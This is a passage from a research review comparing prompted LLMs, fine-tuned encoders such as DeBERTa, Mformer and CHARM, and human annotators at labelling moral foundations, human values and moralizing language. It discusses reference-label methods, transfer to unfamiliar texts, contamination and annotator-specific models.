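Claude's answers also changed, probably because the prompt was different, so the new reference isn't the only cause. Skórski and Landowska's July figures imply that Claude flagged authority in about 23% of tweets. In August it flagged 85% of the tweets that the disagreement model classified as positive and 25% of the others, so it must have flagged more than 25% overall. On Reddit, the share of comments it flagged for loyalty rose from 14% to at least 19%. The published figures can't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the changed answers, but scoring July's answers against August's probabilities would.

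### LLMs against the average annotator

The model gives every annotator an error rate, so Skorski and Landowska could compare the LLMs with people. On average, the LLMs missed 19.4% of positives and people missed 52.7%. The LLMs wrongly flagged 16.1% of negatives, against 10.1% for people, which the paper describes as slightly higher. Averaging its figures separately for each corpus gives a less even picture:

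| Corpus | LLMs: missed | People: missed | LLMs: wrongly flagged | People: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 18% | 51% | 19% | 8% |
| Reddit | 15% | 50% | 17% | 6% |
| News | 23% | 58% | 13% | 15% |

So the LLMs produced about twice as many false alarms as human annotators on the Twitter data and three times as many on the Reddit data. The paper ranks LLMs and people by balanced accuracy, which gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight no matter how rare the positives are. If 100 of 1,000 Reddit comments truly express loyalty, an LLM with the average error rates for that corpus would miss about 15 of them and wrongly flag 154 others. An average annotator would miss 50 and wrongly flag 52. The annotator would make fewer mistakes in total, as would be the case whenever fewer than about 25% of comments express loyalty.

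Which set of labels is better depends on the purpose. *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?*, an article about the study published by Landowska's employer, Kozminski University, argues that misses are the dangerous errors and that false alarms are at worst a sign of oversensitivity. That may be reasonable for a moderator whose flags go to a human reviewer. But someone measuring how common appeals to loyalty are would count 238 in the LLM's labels and 103 in the annotator's, when the true number is 100. The article also says the two researchers are building Moralytics, a platform to measure and adjust the moral sensitivity of AI systems, so they have some stake in the result.

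The LLMs' rankings among annotators vary more than the project's web page suggests. The page, *Estimating Human vs AI Moral Competences*, reports that LLMs typically rank between the 75th and 100th percentiles. In the paper, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick are at the 43rd percentile for fairness on Reddit, meaning that four of the six people who labelled that corpus did better. On whether a Reddit comment had any moral content, both LLMs ranked below all six annotators.

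Their best scores on that question, 93% and 95% balanced accuracy, come from the news corpus. Skorski and Landowska call the combined category unreliable in that corpus because the news data contain only positive labels, so a true negative looks the same as an unlabelled text.

### The LLM's vote on its own answers

To score an LLM, the researchers added it as an extra annotator and refitted the whole model. The code in the paper's appendix matches this description, summing the log-probabilities of all annotators' answers, including those of the LLM being scored. The LLM's answers therefore help determine the labels it is scored against, so Kozminski University is not quite correct to call those labels a human benchmark.

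In the example, an LLM with sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 gives a yes label to the text with one human vote. Multiplying 0.0272 by 0.85 and 0.0361 by 0.15 raises the probability that the true label is yes from 43% to 81%. A no label from the LLM would lower it to 12%. Either way, the estimate of the true label moves towards the LLM's label.

People's labels also count towards their own scores, but an LLM labels every text, while the average Twitter annotator labelled about a sixth of the tweets and the average news annotator about 110 of the 54,867 segments. The number of human labels per text also matters. Tweets have 3.8 on average, Reddit comments 3.4, and news segments 1.3, so at least two thirds of the news segments have only one.

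For those segments, the estimated truth usually matches the LLM's label. Llama 4 Maverick is estimated to miss 8% of the news segments that express care and wrongly flag 14% of those that don't, compared with 60% and 15% for the average person. If 30% of segments express care, and Llama says yes to a segment while the person says no, the probability that it expresses care is 66%. If their answers are reversed, it is 9%. The estimated truth matches Llama's answer in both cases, so Llama's rank at the 98th percentile for care on news is very little evidence of its accuracy.

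The method is not wholly circular. If all annotators' errors are independent, adding another good annotator makes the estimates more accurate and favours nobody in the long run. Simply leaving the LLM out would make it look worse than it is. Scored against probabilities from the three people alone, the LLM in the example would seem to miss 44% of positives instead of 15%, because a text with a 43% probability of being positive counts as 0.43 of a positive even if it is truly negative.

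A cleaner test would estimate the annotators' error tables from their votes alone, then find the LLM error rates that best explain how often it labels a text "yes" at each number of human yes votes. In the example, the LLM would label "yes" 18% of texts with no human yes votes, 45% with one, 79% with two and 85% with three. Only a rate of 15% for both types of error produces that pattern. The Twitter and Reddit corpora have enough votes per text to try this, but the news corpus probably doesn't.

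### Errors that are not independent

The formula multiplies the annotators' probabilities, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent given the true label. This assumption is doubtful for moral language, since some appeals are much easier to notice than others.

Suppose that half the fairness texts are blatant and each annotator catches 80% of them, while the other half are subtle and each annotator catches 10%. Average sensitivity is still 0.45, but a text that only one of three annotators labels as fairness has a 24% chance of expressing it, compared with the 43% calculated by assuming independence. Annotators who trained together may also share habits, which would make three matching answers weaker evidence than if they were independent. These dependencies could favour either the LLM or the people, and the paper doesn't test for them.

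A deeper problem is the true label itself. A patient's record has a correct entry even if nobody knows it. The "reprehensible" abortion message from Hoover and colleagues' guide may not have one, and the model has to treat either its liberal or its conservative reading as an error, most likely the one that fewer annotators share. Skorski and Landowska say that their software could account for annotators' backgrounds, but that the corpora contain too little information about them. (Predicting each annotator's labels separately, as Ren and colleagues did, avoids the assumption of a single truth.)

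### The posts that no annotator marked

Skorski and Landowska did look for evidence outside the model. They showed an independent expert a sample of posts in which an LLM had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert sided with the LLM in the vast majority of cases. This is weaker evidence than it could have been, because the paper doesn't report the number of posts, the exact result, or whether the expert knew which labels came from the LLM. One expert's judgment is also a weak check on a question that divides trained annotators. And because the sample contained only posts where the LLM had found more, it couldn't reveal anything the LLM had missed.

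The paper prints three of these posts with Claude Sonnet 4's labels and reasons, and these examples are less convincing than the summary. In one, a commenter tells somebody to report a stolen cat to the police. Claude labels the comment "authority", reasoning that it appeals to the police to restore order. By that standard, nearly any advice to call the police would express respect for authority.

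Another comment criticises a therapist for telling a man's wife, who is her friend, something she should have kept to herself. Claude marks all five foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that the comment treats a therapist's confidentiality as sacred. The comment is plainly a moral judgment, since it calls the behaviour "immoral and extremely disrespectful". The paper presents this judgment as one that every annotator overlooked, but some may have labelled it "thin morality", a Reddit corpus label that seems to fit the comment well. If the August paper counted that label as no foundation, as Skórski and Landowska did in July, those annotators would appear in the data to have missed the judgment.

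### A majority-rule test without the hard cases

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) kept LLM votes out of the reference labels. They gave Reddit comments to six LLMs, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. They set the reference labels by majority vote, counting a tie as a yes. They also removed many disputed comments, including any that one annotator had called non-moral and another had assigned a foundation. They dropped comments with only one annotator, labels that annotators had marked as uncertain, and the entire French politics section, where agreement was low. This left 5,594 of the 17,886 comments.

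GPT-4 did best with a two-step prompt that asked first whether a comment was moral at all and only then which foundations it expressed. With that prompt, it had a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.48. For authority, it found 67% of the positives, but 81% of its flags were wrong. Under-detection was clearly not its main problem under the majority rule, which is what that rule should produce. Skórski and Landowska reported roughly the opposite with the inclusive rule.

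Bulla and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human annotators on comments about everyday life by removing each of the six annotators from the panel in turn. The removed annotator and GPT-4 both tried to predict the majority label of the others. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.66, against 0.59 for the annotators, with each annotator weighted by the number of labels. With equal weights, the scores were 0.60 and 0.57. The best annotator for each foundation still did slightly better than GPT-4, by 0.71 to 0.69.

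This supports Skorski and Landowska's claim that an LLM can outperform the average annotator, and here the LLM's labels did not help determine the reference labels. The test was easier than theirs, though, because it excluded the comments on which people disagreed most. Some results also depend on very small samples. In the comparison with the best annotator for authority, every recall figure is a multiple of a quarter, which suggests that only four comments were positive.

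The two papers explain the result differently. Skorski and Landowska write that people often miss moral content because of their biases, but their only measure of bias is the misses themselves. Bulla and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is closer to people's average judgment than a single person usually is. Their explanation is simpler because it doesn't require that the LLM detects more moral content than people do. Anyone who labels a lot of posts will skip a few or apply a private rule to others, and a classifier that tracks the consensus avoids both.

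### What this implies for encoders

Beating the average annotator doesn't show that an LLM beats a fine-tuned encoder, which can also track a consensus. Neither study tested an encoder fine-tuned on moral labels. The only encoder that Bulla and colleagues tested was a RoBERTa trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and its F1 was 0.24 at best.

Comparing scores across the two papers by Skórski and Landowska would also be a mistake, because the papers use different reference labels. For authority on tweets, Claude Sonnet 4 has a balanced accuracy of 80% against the August paper's labels but only 64% against the July paper's. DeBERTa scored 81% against the July labels, and nobody has scored it against the August labels.

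The Dawid–Skene assumptions do suggest how such a test would turn out. If a classifier's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, then mistakes in the reference labels shrink the gap between its recall and its false positive rate by a fixed factor:

measured (recall − false positive rate) = *c* × true (recall − false positive rate)

The factor *c* depends only on the reference labels, so it is the same for every classifier tested on the same texts. With the inclusive rule in the example, it is 0.55. This shrinks the LLM's true gap of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 to a measured 0.38, which is why the LLM seemed to miss so much. Balanced accuracy is (1 + gap)/2, so a better reference would raise the scores of all classifiers that do better than chance but leave their order unchanged. DeBERTa's lead over the LLMs in July would grow.

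The independence assumption is least plausible for an encoder that has learned the same annotators' quirks, so DeBERTa could lose some of its in-domain lead when scored against reference labels that correct for those quirks.

A new comparison could also train the encoder on the spread of annotators' answers instead of yes-or-no labels. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, found that RoBERTa matched human disagreement about moral foundations and values better when it was trained this way, using a "soft" loss. Such an encoder could learn to predict that 43% of annotators would say yes for a given text, which an LLM can't express when its prompt allows only "true" or "false".

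## Texts unlike the training data: the MoVa and CHARM experiments

DeBERTa lost most of its lead over Claude when Skórski and Landowska trained it on one corpus and tested it on the other, even though the two corpora, tweets and Reddit comments, are fairly similar. Debate arguments and test items written by psychologists differ much more from both.

One such item describes a head cheerleader who boos her own school's team at a homecoming game. The psychologists wrote it as a breach of loyalty, but Mformer, the set of five RoBERTa models that Nguyen and colleagues trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news, labels it a breach of authority. This may be because Mformer relies on words associated with loyalty. The training texts it scores highest for loyalty are ones like a tweet offering "solidarity and support" and a comment containing the word "unpatriotic". Relying on such words reduces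 the loss during fine-tuning, so training reinforces that reliance. The vignette contains no such word, so recognizing the disloyalty requires knowing that a cheerleader is expected to support the team.

The texts also differ in length and in how they were labelled. The average debate argument has about 70 tokens, compared with 19 for a tweet, so the moral point may be one clause in a long argument about something else. Mformer's training labels follow the inclusive rule, and many texts have several labels. The psychologists wrote each vignette to violate exactly one foundation, and at least 60% of about 30 raters had to agree on which one.

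Nguyen and colleagues tested Mformer on four new datasets, and it beat word lists and simpler trained classifiers almost everywhere. Its AUC ranged from 0.95 for authority in the vignettes down to 0.65 for the hardest foundation in a set of moral rules of thumb. The researchers attribute much of the weak performance to poor reference labels. Their example is persuasive, since the annotators did not mark "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" as fairness. They did not compare Mformer with a prompted LLM.

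### Asking for all the labels at once

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) made that comparison, mainly with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Three of them had also worked on Mformer, so they had no obvious reason to make the encoder look bad.

The MoVa experiments began with the prompt. Some earlier studies had asked the LLM a separate question for each foundation, such as whether the text expresses care, to be answered with 1 or 0. The MoVa prompt lists all five foundations as pairs, such as Care/Harm, and the LLM fills in a 1 or 0 beside each in a single reply. On the Reddit corpus, this prompt gave an F1 of 0.43 for authority and 0.38 for sanctity, compared with 0.17 and 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini with separate questions. The sanctity score is also higher than the best LLM result for Reddit sanctity in Skórski and Landowska's July test (0.345).

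To explain the gain, Chen and colleagues borrowed a method called a classifier chain. In an ordinary chain, classifiers run in sequence, and each receives the text *x* along with the labels predicted so far:

predicted label ℓ = h_ℓ(*x*, label 1, …, label ℓ − 1)

In their version, GPT-4o-mini again answered one question per foundation, but each question included the labels that the all-at-once prompt had produced for the other four. F1 on Reddit rose to about the level of the all-at-once prompt:

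| Foundation | Separate questions | Separate questions plus the other four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | 0.26 | 0.35 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that LLMs benefit from dependencies between the labels, since some foundations tend to occur together. Co-occurrence probably does not explain this much. They measured it with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation for yes-or-no variables. The strongest correlation in the three corpora, between loyalty and sanctity, is 0.24, which means that one label accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in the other. Authority's F1 nearly tripled even though it has no correlation with another foundation stronger than 0.21.

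The other four labels also show the LLM which alternatives exist and how readily to answer yes, since they come from the better prompt. The all-at-once prompt differs from the separate questions in wording as well as in the number of labels. It describes the text as "morality-related" and asks whether the text "involves" a foundation, while the separate questions ask whether it "expresses" one. Both changes probably make a yes more likely, which helps F1 under the inclusive rule. They can't fully explain the better results, because the all-at-once prompt also had a higher AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A useful control would have been to list all five foundations but ask about only one, or to supply random labels for the other four.

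The advice doesn't apply to encoders. Nguyen and colleagues tried a single RoBERTa with five outputs, and its AUC was 11 to 19% lower than that of five separate models.

Adding definitions, labelled examples or lists of moral words to the prompt did not significantly improve the results, and asking the LLM to give reasons before its labels made them significantly worse. Rewording the instruction or reordering the foundations barely changed AUC. The choice of LLM mattered more. With the same prompt on Reddit data, AUC ranged across foundations from 0.59 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.74 to 0.84 for GPT-4o-mini.

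### Mformer against the prompt

Chen and colleagues computed AUC for GPT-4o-mini from the probabilities it gave to the digits 1 and 0 as answers, rescaled to add up to 1. For example, a text with probabilities of 0.697 for 1 and 0.301 for 0 scored 0.70. This made the LLM's results comparable with an encoder's, which Skórski and Landowska's test had not done. DeepSeek's service didn't return usable probabilities, so the AUC results cover only GPT-4o-mini.

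The table shows AUC averaged over the five foundations. Fu and Rizoiu report these averages and credit them to *MoVa*, which shows the results for new datasets mostly as charts.

| Texts | Mformer | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 30,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.89 | 0.77 | – |
| Reddit corpus | 0.84 | 0.80 | – |
| News corpus | 0.72 | 0.68 | – |
| 320 debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
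| 29,239 rules of thumb about everyday life | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 11,375 rules of thumb about chatbots' replies | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 132 psychology vignettes | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Mformer outperforms the prompted LLM on all three corpora it was trained on but does worse on all four new datasets. The difference is by far the largest on the vignettes, where Mformer ranks 19% of pairs wrongly and GPT-4o-mini 4%.

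Small differences in the table are not very reliable. The table gives Mformer an average of 0.70 on the everyday rules of thumb, but Nguyen and colleagues reported 0.70 to 0.80 depending on the foundation, so the average must be higher. It also gives Mformer an average of 0.86 on debate arguments, where they reported 0.81 to 0.86, so that average must be lower. The overall pattern doesn't depend on these two averages. Chen and colleagues reported that the prompt beat Mformer on every foundation in three of the new datasets, and that on debate arguments it scored lower only on loyalty (0.83 against 0.85) and sanctity (0.82 against 0.83). They had also chosen the prompt using the Twitter, Reddit and news data, so they did not tailor it to the new texts.

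### Fine-tuning the LLM

Mformer differs from GPT-4o-mini in both size and training, so the comparison above doesn't show whether fine-tuning itself hurts transfer. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on samples of Mformer's training data and tested it on the four new datasets, again with the all-at-once prompt.

Fine-tuning the LLM on 50 or 300 examples often made it perform worse than it did without fine-tuning, especially on loyalty and sanctity. A sample of 50 contains only nine or ten sanctity texts. Training loss fell to zero at both sizes, which suggests that the model had memorised its examples. With 3,000 examples, it improved on care, authority and fairness but still got worse on loyalty and sanctity.

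With 30,000 examples, the fine-tuned LLM beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons (five foundations on four datasets), but the version with no fine-tuning was still best in 12 of the 20. That is a narrow win, since a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. Still, a near tie is a disappointing result for fine-tuning on 30,000 labels, because the other version needed only an instruction.

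These results help to separate the effects of Mformer's two weaknesses, its smaller size and its training on texts of another kind. On the vignettes, AUC rises from 0.81 for Mformer to 0.92 for the fine-tuned LLM and 0.96 for the prompted one. Most of that gap seems to come from Mformer's smaller size. On the rules of thumb, the two causes look about equally important.

A fifth dataset, of longer passages, was also used to compare prompting with fine-tuned LLMs. Each passage is labeled as supporting a foundation, opposing it or having nothing to do with it. On passages from a new source, prompted GPT-4o-mini did better than a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and a second fine-tuned system. But it was right only 60% of the time, so doing better than fine-tuned models on a new source doesn't show that a classifier is accurate enough to use.

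### Liberty, and values outside the theory

Haidt later proposed a sixth foundation, liberty, which concerns freedom from domination. Mformer can't detect it because nobody trained a sixth model for it. To detect liberty with an LLM, a researcher only has to add a line to the prompt.

On the vignettes, GPT-4o-mini identified liberty with an F1 of 0.97, making a single mistake, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.87. The rules of thumb about chatbots' replies were a harder test because the competing encoders, BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT, had learned to identify liberty from that dataset. Without any training examples, both LLMs did about as well as these encoders and better than the human annotators whose scores the dataset's creators had published. Some of the LLMs' apparent errors are debatable. For example, GPT-4o-mini marked "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships"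 as liberty, which seems correct, but the reference label is negative.

Chen and colleagues went on to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. It describes ten broad goals that motivate people, such as security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. They tested three datasets:

- **Arguments from four regions.** A BERT fine-tuned on arguments from the United States lost to both LLMs even on other US arguments, where GPT-4o-mini had the best macro-F1, 0.44. DeepSeek-V3 did best on arguments from China, India and Africa, though those sets had only 50 to 100 texts each.
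- **Chatbot answers to provocative questions.** Two fine-tuned LLMs won on answers like their training data. On answers to a new set of questions, both prompted LLMs did best, with 87% accuracy.
- **Short social scenarios.** DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate on five of the ten values, a fine-tuned BERT on three and GPT-4o-mini on two. The BERT had trained on scenarios from the same dataset.

So on two of the three datasets, prompting matched or beat an encoder on text like the encoder's training data, which it had not done for moral foundations. However, the encoders were older models, and none was a DeBERTa.

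Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, found the opposite with DeBERTa. They used about 74,000 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, labelled with 19 finer-grained values from Schwartz's later work. DeBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.31 from the text alone, and 0.33 when they combined three versions of it. The best of four prompted LLMs, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.23 with 20 labelled examples in its prompt, and 0.24 when a separate filter first removed sentences that seemed to express no value.

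Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement with *MoVa*. DeBERTa was tested in-domain, and the LLMs had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, because Yeste and Rosso wanted everything to run on a single 8 GB graphics card. Gemma still scored lower than DeBERTa after fine-tuning on the same data (0.24), so a lack of training examples can't be the only reason for the gap. All these scores are low. Many of the 19 values appear in fewer than 3% of sentences, and a sentence taken out of its article often doesn't show which value the writer had in mind.

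Prompting worked less well for a third theory, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, such as dividing resources or caring for kin. On 2,436 paragraphs from descriptions of different societies, GPT-4o-mini's AUC was only about as high as that of a word-counting program built for the theory. For family, the program's AUC was higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.84. Chen and colleagues suggest that LLMs may have seen less text about this theory during training, which fits their finding that including definitions in the prompt helped for this theory.

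### CHARM, a reply from fine-tuning

In September 2026, Fu and Rizoiu presented CHARM, a fine-tuned model designed to work better on texts unlike its training data. Its core is Llama 3.1 8B, an LLM with more than ten times as many parameters as the largest encoders counted as small in this comparison. Like those encoders, CHARM computes a score for each label instead of generating an answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns the five foundations from about 30% of the Twitter, Reddit and news training data, plus 3,245 tweets in four languages from a newer dataset called MFTCXplain. Only a small set of added weights changes, equal to 0.56% of the full model. The second stage freezes this core and uses MFTCXplain alone, whose annotators also marked hate speech and highlighted their rationales, meaning the words that justified each label. Three additional parts then shape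 the prediction:

- A rationale selector estimates which tokens an annotator would highlight. CHARM averages the token vectors with weights *a* = (1 − α) × *a*_model + α × *a*_rationale, where training sets α, so the highlighted words count for more.
- A word list for the cooperation theory scores the text on seven themes, and the model learns how these relate to the moral foundations.
- An estimate of whether the text is hate speech adjusts the result.

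Fu and Rizoiu compared CHARM with Mformer and with the MoVa prompt on GPT-4o-mini. To compute F1, they set every model's thresholds on a shared validation set, which removes one of the unfair advantages that encoders had in earlier tests.

| New dataset | AUC: CHARM | AUC: MoVa prompt | F1: CHARM | F1: MoVa prompt | F1: Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
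| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Rules about chatbots' replies | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Psychology vignettes | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

CHARM beats Mformer on all five datasets in both AUC and F1. It has a higher F1 than the prompt on debate arguments and Instagram comments, but a lower F1 on the other three. Fu and Rizoiu claim in their abstract that CHARM surpasses the "supervised baselines" on every new dataset, but in their results the GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 30,000 texts did better on the vignettes, by 0.92 to 0.89.

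Both of CHARM's F1 wins over the prompt are shaky. When Fu and Rizoiu repeated the debate test on five different splits of the data, F1 had a standard deviation of 0.08, larger than CHARM's lead of 0.05. The other win was on Instagram comments that resemble MFTCXplain, which was part of CHARM's training data. The comments are in Portuguese, one of MFTCXplain's languages, and like MFTCXplain they come from a hate speech dataset. A version of CHARM trained without MFTCXplain had an AUC of 0.69 on them, well below the prompt's 0.78. Mformer's AUC was 0.62, probably more because its training data was almost entirely English than because of the comments' moral content.

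The experiments that removed parts of CHARM are difficult to interpret. Removing the cooperation theory lowered F1 on the vignettes from 0.67 to 0.50, which Fu and Rizoiu treat as evidence that the theory helps with unfamiliar texts, but it also slightly raised AUC on both sets of rules of thumb. Removing the Reddit comments from the training data reduced AUC on the vignettes from 0.89 to 0.53, close to chance, and on tweets from 0.87 to 0.66, although the model still had thousands of tweets to learn from. A failed training run would explain these drops better than any special value of Reddit comments.

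CHARM shows that a fine-tuned model can transfer much better than Mformer without many more labels. It doesn't show that fine-tuning has caught up with prompting in 2026, because the two prompted models it was compared with, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, are far weaker than the strongest LLMs available when the paper appeared. Even so, Qwen had the highest F1 of any model on the vignettes (0.79).

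### Had the LLMs already seen the answers?

The prompted LLM's biggest win, on the vignettes, is also its most suspect. The vignettes come from a 2015 psychology paper that sorts them by foundation, and GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, may well have been trained on that paper or others that reprint its items. If so, the vignettes were new only to Mformer. This problem, known as contamination, also affects the other datasets, since all of them except the labels on the Instagram comments were public by 2022. It could also have helped CHARM, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024.

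Chen and colleagues didn't test for contamination, but one of their side experiments shows how it might look. They gave GPT-4o-mini the 30 items of the standard moral foundations questionnaire, which psychologists have reprinted for years. The model identified the intended foundation for every item, though it added a second foundation for four of them. It may have memorized the answers, but the items are so direct ("Whether or not someone was cruel") that it could probably have classified them correctly anyway.

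The same doubt applies to the vignettes. Each one illustrates a single foundation, so anyone who knows the theory should find it easier to classify than a real tweet, and general knowledge of the theory is a legitimate advantage. Memorised labels are a less likely explanation for the results on the rules of thumb, which number in the tens of thousands and have noisy labels that nobody could guess from the theory. The Twitter and Reddit corpora were also public, yet the prompted LLM did worse than Mformer on them. Contamination could have inflated the 0.96 on the vignettes, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern of results.

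It would take little work to test this directly by writing 100 new vignettes, having people label them, and checking whether the LLM's lead shrinks. Fu and Rizoiu came close to doing this. To check CHARM on tweets about COVID-19, they had three people label 100 of them from scratch, so those labels could not have been in any LLM's training data. CHARM's AUC was 0.84, averaged over virtues and vices, but they reported no score for a prompted LLM on the same tweets.

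## Moralizing language and annotators who disagree

Nearly all the scores so far measure how well a classifier matches a single label per text, even when the annotators disagreed about the text. If both sides had good reasons, it isn't obvious whose judgment a classifier should reproduce.

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *The Moralization Corpus* with a category they had defined themselves. They define a moralization as a passage that invokes a moral value to justify a demand. The demand can be explicit, as in "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals", or implicit. For example, a writer who complains that women still earn less than men, although the constitution guarantees equality, is implicitly demanding equal pay. Moral vocabulary alone is not enough. A report that researchers collected data on child poverty does not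 count, even though it names a moral problem, because it makes no demand.

Their corpus contains 11,503 short German passages from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and court reports.

### Five people and 35 model runs

To compare people and LLMs directly, Becker and colleagues had five annotators label 150 passages. Three were experts (the project leader and two doctoral researchers with more than a year on the project), and two were student assistants who had joined a few months earlier. All five worked from the same detailed prompts as the LLMs and answered yes or no. The LLMs were GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Cohere's Command A and Mistral Small 3.2, each tested with seven prompts, for a total of 35 runs.

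The students labelled 23 to 24% of the passages as moralizing, the experts 38% on average, and the LLMs 59%. Becker and colleagues say the experts labelled more passages than the students because the project's definition is broader than the everyday idea of moralizing, and people learn to see more cases as they work with it. They attribute the LLMs' higher figure to surface cues such as moral words and verbs like "must".

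Part of their evidence for the second explanation is weak. Of the passages that people and models both clearly labelled as moralizing, 90% had at least five moral words, compared with 25% of those both clearly labelled as not moralizing. But people and models agreed on all these passages, so the figures can't show that the models depend on moral words more than people do. The models' misses are better evidence. In 43 of the 51 cases where a model missed a moralization because it overlooked the demand, the demand was implicit.

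The three percentages don't show who is right. The experts know what the definition is meant to cover, but the prompt evidently doesn't convey all of it, since students with the same prompt labelled far fewer passages. The LLMs may be applying the definition badly or taking its wording more literally than the people who wrote it.

The corpus's own reference labels make the experts' 38% look less authoritative. Under those labels, 73 of the 150 passages (49%) are moralizations, about halfway between the experts' share and the LLMs'. The labels came from a slower procedure, in which three experts reread the test passages that the first round had marked "no". This added 278 moralizations, and 45% of the test set is now positive, compared with 18% of the rest of the corpus. However, rereading only the negatives could only raise the share.

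The LLMs' published scores seem to be based on the labels from before that rereading. With the shortest prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku has an accuracy of 39% and a balanced accuracy of 56%. Those figures are consistent with about 31% of passages being positive, but not with 45%. The best macro-F1, 0.78 for Cohere's model, may therefore count as false positives some labels that the experts later accepted.

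Becker and colleagues also report how often people and models were nearly unanimous, and their percentages imply this breakdown of the 150 passages:

| | At least 4 of 5 people say yes | People split 3 to 2 | At least 4 of 5 people say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of model runs say yes | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| Model runs split | 2 | 12 | 38 |
| At least 80% of model runs say no | 0 | 0 | 36 |

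In all twelve sharp conflicts, the models answered yes and the people no. Becker and colleagues classify ten of the twelve as borderline. One is a letter to the editor whose writer argues that most defendants need an oral hearing and complains that the reading of indictments has become "an undignified ritual". The model labelled it moralizing in 33 of the 35 runs, while four of the five people did not. There is a good case for the models' label, since the writer makes a demand and appeals to dignity.

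On average, two of the five annotators agreed on 80% of the passages, and the experts agreed with one another most. The models agreed with the annotators much less. A student who answers yes for 24% of passages and a model that answers yes for 59% can agree on at most 65%. Becker and colleagues report that the models agreed even less with the experts than with the students.

### A separate component for each annotator

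Ren and colleagues added a layer to BERT so that the classifier can learn to predict each annotator's labels instead of choosing between annotators.

Ren and colleagues trained on the Twitter corpus's 128,418 individual annotations. Each annotation is a separate training example, so a tweet with four annotators appears four times, possibly with conflicting labels. They count 23 annotators, ten more than the corpus's creators reported. For each foundation, a separate model classifies the tweet as virtue, vice or absent.

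BERT's 768-number vector for the tweet, *h*, is the same for every annotator. The simpler of two versions converts *h* into three totals, one per class, and then adds three numbers that belong to annotator *j*:

totals = *W* *h* + *b* + *B*_j

Suppose the shared part of the model produces totals of 0.2 for purity's virtue, −1 for its vice and 1 for "absent" on a tweet. An annotator with no bias would choose "absent" with a probability of 63%. For an annotator with biases of +1, 0 and −0.5, the totals become 1.2, −1 and 0.5, and the probability of choosing "virtue" is 62%. The simpler version adds only 69 numbers to the model, three for each annotator.

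The larger version shortens *h* to a vector *z* of 256 numbers and gives every annotator a complete output layer:

totals = *W*_j *z* + *b*_j

This takes 771 numbers per annotator, and it lets the model learn that somebody reads one kind of tweet as a matter of purity but not another kind. Ren and colleagues tested both versions on tweets that the model had not seen, by annotators whom it had. The table gives macro-F1 for predicting individual annotations:

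| Foundation | Ordinary BERT | Three numbers per annotator | Output layer per annotator | Gain of the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.751 | 0.077 |
| Fairness | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.749 | 0.052 |
| Loyalty | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.700 | 0.079 |
| Authority | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.713 | 0.140 |
| Purity | 0.563 | 0.627 | 0.729 | 0.166 |

Ren and colleagues draw on moral psychology to explain the pattern. People across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer endorse loyalty, authority and purity, so annotators are more likely to disagree about those three. This explanation fits the results for authority and purity well, but loyalty gained hardly more than care.

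The simpler version seems mainly to have learned how often each annotator uses each label. When Ren and colleagues replaced its learned numbers with ones computed directly from those frequencies, it did about as well. The larger version must have learned something more, because it scored higher on every foundation.

The method has two drawbacks. It requires many labels from each annotator (about 5,600 on average here), and it requires specifying whose answer to predict, though a new post on a platform has no assigned annotator. Ren and colleagues tried averaging the predictions for all 23 annotators and scoring the result against merged labels. The simpler version then matched an ordinary BERT trained on merged labels, but the larger one did much worse. Some groups of annotators had labelled no tweets in common, so the average included predictions from many output layers on topics that their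 annotators had never seen.

### Can an LLM predict how people will split?

An LLM can take a new annotator's past labels in its prompt, with no retraining. The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition tested this approach against fine-tuned encoders. Its two tasks were to predict the distribution of labels for each text and to predict each annotator's label (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, whether two questions are paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another, so none concerned morality.

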